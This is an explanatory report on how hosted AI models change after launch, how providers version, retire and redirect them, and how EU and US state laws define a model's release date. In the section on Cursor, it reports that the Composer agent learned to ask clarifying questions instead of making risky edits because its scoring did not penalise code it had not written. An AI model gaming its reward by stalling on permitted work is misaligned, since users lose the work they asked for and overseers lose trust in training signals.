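# When a Continually Updated AI Model Counts as Released: Dates, Versions and Accountability

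## How a deployed model changes, and which rules count from its release

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its provider controls. The provider is the company that develops the model and supplies it under its own name, such as OpenAI with the models behind ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. Customers use the model without receiving a copy. They send text or images over the internet, through a chat window or an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and get an answer back.

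Many legal rules count from the day a product reaches the market or the buyer. Warranties commonly run from delivery. New safety laws often give products already on sale more time to comply, and the right to claim for an injury can expire a set number of years after the product was first sold. These dates are easy to find for a kettle, because the kettle that injures someone is the same object that left the shop. But a provider can change a hosted model on any day, for every customer at once, without changing the name customers see. Whether such a change resets any of these dates depends partly on the law and partly on what the provider changed.

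### What answers a request

The core of a language model is its weights. The model is a network of simple units, and each connection between two units has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects the other. Training adjusts the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that they normally stay fixed after release. Praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change them, and when Claude seems to remember a customer, the software is looking up notes in a separate database.

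Several other components sit between the customer and the weights. System instructions are text that the provider places before each conversation to set the model's tone and rules. Filters, which are often small models themselves, check the question or the answer and can block either. Retrieval fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the request, so that the model can use text that was not in its training data. A router decides which of several models gets the question. The provider can also lower the numerical precision of the weights, storing each with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its output.

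Two customers can therefore call the same weights and get different behaviour. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives examples from companies that host other firms' models. Microsoft's Azure service has a content filter, on by default, that OpenAI's own API lacks. Together AI runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit number format, while Groq runs the same weights at an undisclosed precision.

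### Which changes touch the weights

Further training by the provider changes the weights directly. It is less clear whether fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples, often at a customer's request, changes the model. The provider can retrain a copy of the whole model, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones added to them. Transformer compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook. Strictly speaking, the base model has not changed, but the customer now gets answers from a different set of weights.

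Quantisation means rounding the weights to a lower precision. It involves no new training and is meant to keep behaviour the same, but it changes the weights, and Abraham and Bucknall count it as a change to the model itself.

Changes to instructions, filters, retrieval, tools or routing are system-layer changes. They leave the model's weights unchanged, but can matter as much to a user as retraining does. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record many of them. On 22 January 2026, the company rewrote the system instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. Routing can also change which model responds without altering any model. In an October 2025 entry, OpenAI described a router that moves sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one the user had selected.

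Providers can also adjust how long a model works on a problem before it answers. OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026 and shortened a third by mistake. It restored the third on 4 February.

Some changes to the serving software are meant only to increase speed. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* for API customers reported that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster with the same weights. An entry of 13 March is harder to classify because it doesn't specify whether any weights changed. OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the model can process, without renaming the model, and told customers that some image tasks might improve.

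### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A snapshot is one fixed set of weights with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point at one snapshot today and at another next month. An alias can look just like a snapshot's identifier. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot whose weights Anthropic commits not to change. The company still reserves the right to change the router, the safety filters and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) around a fixed snapshot.

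Aliases also give one release two dates, the day the new model comes out and the day the alias switches to it. Anthropic's *Models overview* said in 2025 that aliases moved to a new snapshot "typically within a week of the new release". Until the alias moved, customers who called it still got the old model.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour that the provider does not disclose with a named version and a date. The definition includes system-layer changes, so an undisclosed new filter is a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

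Real cases fall between these two extremes. OpenAI cut thinking time on 10 January 2026 but didn't include the change in its release notes until the 4 February entry, so anyone relying on those notes was unaware of it for 25 days. OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, the day the update began, but kept the model's name. On a strict reading of the definition, this is only half a disclosure, because users can say when the model changed but have no separate names for the old and new versions.

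### How often models change

OpenAI offers API customers an alias, chat-latest, that points to a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released or updated it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. The August update also switched the alias from the latest "Instant" model to the latest model available to paying Plus and Pro subscribers. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in use for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

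A version can also be in service only briefly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Anyone harmed by an answer from that week would have to trace it to a version no longer in service.

The code editor Cursor has the fastest documented schedule. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company retrains Tab on its users' reactions. In the paper's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score of a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make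 a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The method needs reactions to the current model, because reactions to an earlier one no longer measure the behaviour that training is adjusting. Each training step therefore requires a new release to users. Releasing a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. That would allow twelve to sixteen releases a day if the loop ran around the clock, but the company says only that it releases new models "frequently throughout the day". The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

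By March 2026 Cursor was doing much the same with Composer, an agent that writes code and runs commands on its own. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, once it has passed a set of tests. They also report that Composer at one stage developed an unintended habit of asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring did not penalise code it had not written. To its credit, the company caught this through monitoring and changed the scoring, but the episode suggests that testing before each release may not be enough to describe a model updated this often.

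### Has a general model that learns from use been released?

Tab and Composer are specialised tools. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that, as of December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, an ability researchers call continual learning.

The nearest thing to a counterexample in 2026 is Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's AI company, which went into public beta on 17 February. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, the model improves every week from real-world use. AIgazine describes a weekly cycle in which the company deploys the model, collects feedback, trains on it and compares versions before the next release. Neither is a first-hand technical account. If they are accurate, the process resembles Cursor's loop at a slower pace, with the company producing and releasing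 each new version. Grok's maker has since bought Cursor, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that it had trained the next model, Grok 4.5, alongside the coding tool. Training the model this way doesn't show that it keeps learning after release, though it might bring the two methods together.

Another candidate is the business software company Writer, whose models periodically incorporate recent lessons into their weights, according to Radical Ventures, an investor in the company. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups working on some form of learning from use. It finds that stored memories and revised instructions are arriving first, and that routine changes to the weights are still harder. So companies have certainly released models retrained on users' behaviour, but none of these accounts establishes that anyone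 has released a general model whose weights update automatically as people use it.

Each Cursor checkpoint can be dated because the company can log when it goes live, even if there are several in a day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes continual learning proper, in which a model drifts from the version its testers examined without any deliberate update. In that case there may be no event to log, and so no clear date for the change.

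### The rules that need a date

Statutes differ in their wording and exceptions, but the usual starting events are these:

| Rule | Starting event |
|---|---|
| Transition rules for products that predate a new law | First supply on the market (in EU law, "placing on the market") |
| Safety tests before release | The planned release, which the test must precede |
| Period for which a test result holds | The test itself, on a particular version |
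| Audit certificates | Issue of the certificate |
| Approval of changes in advance | The regulator's acceptance of the plan |
| Warranties | Delivery to the buyer, or the start of supply |
| Limitation periods for injury claims | Often the day the injured person learns of the harm |
| Expiry periods (statutes of repose in US law) | The product's release or sale |
| Time limits on fines | The breach, or the end of a continuing breach |
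| Recalls | Discovery of a danger in products already in use |

The same injury can be subject to both a limitation period, which gives a person a fair chance to sue after finding out what happened, and an expiry period, which ends all claims after a set time, even for people who have not yet found out.

Only some of the rules in the table depend on release in the strict sense. A warranty depends on a transaction with one buyer, so two subscribers to the same service can have different warranty dates. A limitation period can depend on what one injured person knew. An update doesn't change the date of that person's discovery, but it can make it much harder to establish which version gave the harmful answer.

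### A running example

Suppose a company sells a subscription app that gives advice on medical symptoms. The app runs on M, a hosted model that another company provides. For simplicity, M and the app both reach their first users on one day and the public on a later day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | Closed preview, for invited users only |
| 16 November 2026 | General release |
| 18 January 2027 | M's provider changes a filter and does not announce it |
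| 1 March 2027 | M's provider puts new weights behind the name M |
| 10 June 2027 | The app maker fine-tunes M for its own use |
| 15 September 2027 | A user follows the app's advice and suffers an injury |
| 1 February 2028 | The user learns that the advice was the cause |

On the day of the injury, the product is 345 days old counted from the closed preview, 303 from the general release, 240 from the filter change, 198 from the new weights, and 97 from the fine-tuning. Neither the app maker nor the injured user can establish the date of the filter change without the provider's records.

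## What a model's version name guarantees

The app maker in the running example cannot inspect M's weights or filters. It can call the model by name and read what the provider publishes about that name. Two studies from 2026 compare how much providers keep unchanged under such names. In August, Abraham and Bucknall scored what providers disclose about versions and changes. In November, Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* analysed what providers promise in their documentation and contracts.

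### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall assessed nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They used only public documents and ordinary API access. Their 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, retirement policy, differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and how easily outsiders can repeat or monitor results. Seven questions concern whether published safety tests can be traced to the version on sale.

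A yes-or-no question is worth one point. Questions with a numerical answer, such as the days of notice before a retirement, are worth up to three, and list questions are worth one point per item. The maximum is 37, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chatbot. The average was 16.4. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8, although Cohere's 22 out of 35 is a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's score.

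One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. The paper also gives the number of providers that document behaviour changes in existing versions as both three and four. Small differences in the totals therefore mean little. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples whenever every provider scored zero on a question. But a zero only means that they found no public evidence, and a provider may still keep excellent records internally.

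| What the provider does | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

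Pinning means calling a fixed snapshot by its own identifier instead of by an alias. All nine providers use names that look precise enough for this, but only five document that such a name will always refer to the same snapshot.

Anthropic is the provider that names the snapshot it tested, though it deserves only partial credit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company's report on how it tested the model, states that the tests ran on the final released snapshot. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a sensible way to look for danger, but they may overstate what the released model can do.

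The provider supplies the model name returned with each API response, so no provider passes the matching test. A customer who sees "claude-opus-4-7" in the response cannot independently check whether the name is accurate.

Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running. Eight of the nine companies publish a changelog, but the entries mostly record launches and prices, and only two companies flag changes that affect safety.

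### Ten releases called deepseek-chat

DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. When it combined its chat and coding models into DeepSeek V2.5, it kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder and pointed both to the new model, so that customers' software would keep working. The model behind deepseek-chat changed about once every two months, with ten documented releases in nineteen months.

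DeepSeek published notes on these updates, so a customer who logged the date of each request can look up which release answered it. The name "deepseek-chat" without a date isn't enough to identify the release, whether it appears in a customer's logs or in a test report. DeepSeek kept requests to that name working, as promised, but gave customers no way to stay with a release they had already tested.

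The aliases have since changed again. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, DeepSeek deprecated deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner on 24 July 2026 (announced that customers should stop using those names) and mapped them to two modes of a single model, deepseek-v4-flash. Names that had once suggested two models now selected whether one model reasons at length before it answers.

### The GPT-5 system card

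GPT-5 has far more thorough documentation than most models. OpenAI's forty-page system card gives safety results for each category of harm and for several variants, but Abraham and Bucknall could not connect those results to a product that a customer can call.

The GPT-5 System Card refers to the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for families of models. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Nothing in the card links the two sets of names, so an auditor who queries the dated snapshot doesn't know whether it produced the published results. OpenAI's usage policies don't identify the tested version either, because they apply to the whole service.

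An auditor could try to close the gap by repeating the tests on the dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026. After that, the only access the company mentions is dedicated capacity, which some developers may be able to arrange with its sales team.

### Terms that restrict testing

Independent tests could partly make up for missing disclosure, but many providers' terms of service discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine as restricting benchmarking (running standard tests to measure or compare models).

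The count of six depends on a broad reading of the terms. Only Cohere's mention benchmarking outright, barring use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against competing products, which a provider could plausibly apply to benchmarking. On a strict reading, the count falls to one. Cohere also has the highest percentage score of the nine, which weakens the case for treating disclosure as a sign of openness.

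Providers do enforce the broader clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of them, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so we can infer little from this about how Anthropic would treat a university. Facchini made 248,400 API calls to test five providers' models for bias, so the terms evidently haven't stopped academic testing. Under these terms, though, auditors still depend on the provider's tolerance.

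### What can change behind a pinned name

Four of the six companies in Facchini's analysis offer pinned names. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a pinned name will not change. That promise does not cover the router, the filters, infrastructure or default settings.

The service a customer receives can change even when the model's weights do not, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. The Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Anthropic then redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. This kept its promise about the snapshot, but a customer whose requests the new filter blocked would still have noticed a change.

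OpenAI warns that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it doesn't give the dates. Across the documents, Facchini found that providers date the replacement or retirement of a model but rarely date changes in how they serve an existing one. Anthropic's notice about Fable 5 is an exception.

Serving can also go wrong by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while its API stayed the same. One bug misrouted up to 16% of requests. The researchers also tested Claude through its web interface and found that Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and a language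 model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so chance could also explain the result.

By pinning its app to a snapshot of M, the app maker could have avoided the new weights of 1 March 2027, at least until the provider retired the old ones. The app maker would still have received the new filter of 18 January.

### Content hashes

Some customers use a model through a host such as Azure or Together AI. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts on four extra criteria: whether they name the underlying version, disclose details such as numerical precision, give each deployment an unchangeable identifier, and keep records of old deployments. Fireworks AI met two, while AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three. Only Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs each model.

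Replicate has the strongest system of identification. It labels every deployment with a content hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Two files that differ by even one digit almost never produce the same hash. Replicate also keeps old versions available under their hashes, so an evaluator can record a hash in March and expect to run the same files with it in September. Replicate is a commercial service, so its system is good evidence that fixed identification is technically feasible.

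A hash covers only the files that went into it. If a provider hashed M's weights alone, the hash would have changed on 1 March 2027 but not on 18 January, when only the filter changed. Changes to system instructions, routing or retrieved documents would not alter it either. A provider could hash those components too, though a retrieval system that searches the live web has no fixed contents to hash.

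Abraham and Bucknall write that the hash lets an evaluator verify that the two deployments are identical to the last bit. This slightly overstates what a remote customer can verify, because the customer receives the hash from the host and cannot recalculate it without the files. If the model's weights are public, someone could download them and compare, but with a closed model the customer still has to trust the company. A new hash also doesn't show how much has changed, since rounding the weights slightly and replacing the whole model would both produce one.

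### How much notice providers give

A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. To see how much warning customers get, Facchini collected 43 passages from six companies' public documents as they stood on 29 October 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models Facchini used. Facchini sorted the passages alone, with help from a language model, so there was again no second rater. The analysis leaves out privately negotiated contracts, which may be more generous.

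| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised models; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not in general release | mistral-large-2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Five notices in 2026: 60 to 62 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: removal date only |
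| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | gemini-2.0-flash: 3.5 months |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice periods in two cases. Both companies had promised six months' notice and gave about three. Mistral announced on 27 February 2026 that it would retire mistral-large-2411, and did so on 31 May. OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

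OpenAI's current deprecations page confirms the GPT-4.1 dates and lists the same dates for GPT-4o and the smaller versions of both models. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI has not said that either applies here. Some developers complained in an October thread on the OpenAI community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". These two failures don't establish a pattern, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 customers exactly six months' notice.

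A provider can also shorten the notice it promises before retiring a model. In autumn 2024, Anthropic promised in *Model Deprecations* at least six months' notice for all but its oldest models, and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. By October 2025, it promised only 60 days' notice. The current page, *Model deprecations*, still gives a date before which each active model will not be retired, but the heading is now "Tentative retirement date".

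The change affected customers who had already chosen a model. Anthropic was selling the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it still promised six months' notice, but when it announced the model's retirement in August 2025, customers had 76 days to switch. Anthropic has kept the shorter promise since.

The same model can also be retired on different dates on different platforms. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from the chatbot, but made no change to the API, where customers can use the model for another eleven months. Anthropic lets Amazon Bedrock set its own retirement dates. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. A rule that counts from the day a model leaves the market would have to specify which date applies.

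### When the old name leads to a new model

Requests for a retired model usually return an error, but Google increasingly redirects them to another model. It released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price that was to last until 31 December. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. The name gemini-3.7-flash had referred to the original model for 56 days, and Google had given no earlier warning in the changelog.

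The replacement mostly does better on Google's own tests. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the score on a test of command-line work rose from 81.6% to 90.8%, and on a banking test from 30.9% to 38.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. Many customers will be happy with the change. But gemini-3.7-flash looks like the name of one particular version, and customers who tested their apps on it are now running them on a different model. As Facchini points out, Google disclosed the switch on its website but not in the model's responses.

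This is a recent change. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described models as completely turned off after shutdown. On Google's separate business platform, a request for a retired model still typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud. An error breaks the app, but the app maker learns of the retirement that day. After a redirect, the app keeps working, and an app maker who doesn't read the changelog may never find out that the model changed, or when.

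Other redirects have followed. On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated and will continue to be served until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated two of them 45 days later. Since 1 December, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite. From 15 December, requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google launched in October as its most capable model, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google announced that switch two weeks in advance.

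### What the contracts promise

Facchini found no clause in any of the public contracts that guarantees a stable model or commits the provider to a fixed notice period. All of them reserve the provider's right to change or discontinue the service.

Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. Mistral's come closest to a commitment: they require "reasonable" notice before discontinuation but don't specify a number of days. Together AI guarantees stability only if a customer negotiates it in an order form. Anthropic's documentation provides for 60 days' notice, but its commercial terms do not, and they let it end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's customers may terminate if the company materially reduces the service's functionality. In Facchini's reading, customers get a right to leave but no right to a stable model. Consumer law may give some customers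 more protection than their contracts do.

### Why providers keep this freedom

Providers have good reasons to change some things without warning. If someone discovers how to make a model help with a cyberattack, the provider should block the method at once, and announcing the new filter in advance would give attackers time to use the method. OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini snapshot in June 2025, after a rise in flagged content, was similarly urgent. Concerns about safety and abuse can justify immediate changes to filters, instructions and routing, and sometimes the removal of a whole model. They are a weaker reason for saying nothing afterwards, because a provider can record that it changed a filter on 18 January without explaining how to get around it.

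Cost and capacity are behind many of the other changes. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Google gave a similar reason in September for limiting access to Gemini 2.5. In an email that a developer posted under the title *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was retiring a set of older models to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. These reasons explain retirements, and cost could also explain lower numerical precision or routing to a cheaper model. But a company can usually foresee a shortage of computing power and plan for it, so short notice is harder to excuse than in an emergency. Cost also doesn't explain why a provider would keep precision secret, since Together AI publishes it.

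A redirect also keeps customers' software running. Google could continue to redirect requests and still include the replacement model's name in every response.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter rules because disclosure creates compliance work, exposes companies to audits and reduces their flexibility. These burdens are real, particularly for a company that adjusts its filters every week. But a dated log of changes, which Abraham and Bucknall propose for system-layer components, would be much less burdensome than a full round of safety tests after each change.

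## Which event counts as the first release

A provider with a complete log of its model's versions still has to decide which entry is the release. Models usually reach people in stages. Employees use a new model first, perhaps followed by a few chosen customers. The provider may enter it anonymously on a public leaderboard or show it to a fraction of its existing users. The provider may then open the model to everyone under an "experimental" label before declaring it generally available, and some providers also publish the weights. The EU's AI Act and the laws of three US states each pick out one of these stages, using different definitions.

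### The EU definitions

The AI Act's main definition, in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3*, has two parts. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose AI model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" is the first time this happens, so a model is placed on the market only once, and later customers receive a model already on the market.

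"Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, for the system's intended purpose. The term applies to AI systems but not to models. In the running example, M is a model and the symptom app is a system built on it, so M has only one possible starting event, while the app has two. A clinic that bought the app for its staff would be a deployer, but someone using it privately would not, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

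Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development until the provider places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) finds it unclear how far the exemption covers the ways companies now test models.

The exemption ends when the provider places the model on the market, so it cannot settle whether giving the model to outside testers counts as doing so. The exclusion of real-world testing also fits models poorly. The Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and a company comparing two versions of a chatbot mostly wants to know which one people prefer. Under a literal reading,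 much testing of models with the public may therefore not be "testing in real-world conditions".

Which event counts as the first release matters more for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 60 gives providers of high-risk systems a regulated way to test on real people, with a testing plan, registration, official oversight and informed consent. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, so a test of a model either stays outside the Act or triggers all of the provider's duties at once.

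### "Deploy" in three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the word "deploy". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software, unless the primary purpose of giving access is to develop or evaluate the model. A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

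New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also has this definition, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* widens the exception slightly, to access for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". The research has to be about the model, so the exception would not apply to a biology laboratory that uses a model to study proteins.

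In all three states, a company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report must also give "the release date of the frontier model", but none of the laws defines that phrase. A company that deploys a model to forty business customers in October and announces it to the public in November could defend either date as the release date.

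### Applying the definitions to each stage

The table treats each event as the first time anyone outside the development team used the model. If an earlier event already counted as the first release, later ones do not.

| Event | EU: placing a general-purpose model on the market | US states: "deploy" |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Only if essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights; stricter for the largest models | No |
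| Closed preview | Probably, if customers use it for their own work | Yes, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation |
| Anonymous leaderboard | Unsettled | Probably not |
| A/B test on live users | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| "Experimental" public access | Almost certainly | Probably |
| General availability | Yes | Yes |
| Publication of weights | Yes, if part of a commercial activity | Yes |

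The EU and the states differ most on internal use. In its answers to common questions about general-purpose models, the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Recital 97, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes purely internal uses that do neither. This would exclude a model that only summarises staff meetings, but not one that decides which customers get a refund. But Schnurr points out that a back-office model can gradually become part of a service to customers without the company ever supplying the model to anyone, and then no particular day marks the change.

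The recital also makes special mention of models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause harm across the whole market. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Schnurr reads the recital as denying these models the internal-use exclusion. The states' threshold is ten times higher, so on that reading any model large enough for SB 53 is also presumed too risky for the exclusion. A reasonable objection is that the Act defines placing on the market as a kind of supply, and a company that uses its own model supplies it to nobody. The Commission's interpretation does not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say.

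Under the state laws, a company's own use is not deployment, because its employees are not third parties. An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model oneself, except for training and evaluation, but the final definition dropped this. The three states regulate internal use separately. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. They must also publish a safety framework that covers the decision to use a model "extensively internally". This design seems sensible to me only if the state reads the summaries, which are confidential.

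The laws give little guidance on how many customers a closed preview needs to count as a release. The Commission's examples of first supply, as Freshfields lists them, include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, so a single customer can be enough. Under the state laws, whether a preview counts depends on the purpose of the access. A bank that spends two weeks trying to break a model is evaluating it. If the bank's staff then use it to answer customers' letters, evaluation is no longer the main purpose, even if the provider still calls the arrangement a preview.

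Leaderboards such as LMArena let visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Schnurr reports that many new models appear on these sites before their commercial release. This is evaluation in the ordinary sense, so it probably falls within the states' exception, although some visitors will use the models for real work. Anonymous entries raise a further problem under EU law, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market under its own name or trademark. A company could argue that it had not yet become the model's provider, though a regulator might well reject that argument because accepting it would reward companies for hiding their names.

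In an A/B test, the company switches some users of an existing product to the new model and compares the results. Schnurr notes that EU regulators could treat this either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The state laws are similarly ambiguous, because the company wants to evaluate the model while the user just wants an answer. If only the company's purpose counts, the exception could be very wide. A frontier developer that kept retraining on users' reactions, as Cursor does with Tab, could claim that it was always evaluating and had never deployed anything. Asking users to opt in would make the claim more credible, at least for a short test.

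Publishing a model's weights clearly counts as a release under both sets of rules. Freshfields' list includes public repositories, and the state definitions mention copying and modification. If customers already use the model through an API, publishing the weights is not its first release in the EU. It also does not clearly require a second report in the states, where the duty applies to new or substantially modified models. This is a weakness in a rule based on first release, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the provider's filters. A risk assessment that relied on those filters would no longer describe how people can use the model.

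### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". Paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app that day, and Google extended it to free users within the week. Google published the model card, a short document describing the model and its safety tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It made the model generally available on 17 June.

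Critics said that Google had promised to publish such documents when it released a model. In 2023 it had agreed with the White House to publish reports on all significant new public releases, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 it signed further safety commitments. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that Google considered the model an experimental release and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Doshi also said that Google had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them.

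Google published the model card two months before general availability, earlier than under the plan Doshi had described. But that plan depended on treating a model open to the general public as unreleased. Calling the model "experimental" probably wouldn't help under the EU definition, which covers free supply and has no exception for experimental products. In California, a company could cite the label as evidence that it was mainly evaluating the model, but that would be hard to believe if it was offering the model to paying subscribers for everyday use. Neither law's duties applied in March 2025, so the dispute was only about voluntary promises.

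A dispute in June 2026 concerned what Anthropic disclosed when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after researchers and developers objected. The release date was clear, but knowing it gave customers no warning that the model would be less useful for some of their work.

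### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after that launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

The EU date should still be 9 June, assuming that European customers had access then. The Act uses the date of first supply, and its definition does not set a new date after an interruption. The state definitions are less clear because, read literally, they cover restoring access, which makes the model available again. But the duty to publish a report applies only to a new or substantially modified model, and the weights had not changed.

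The remaining change is the new filter. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique that prompted the controls in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic would initially decide whether adding the filter is a substantial modification, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they make that decision.

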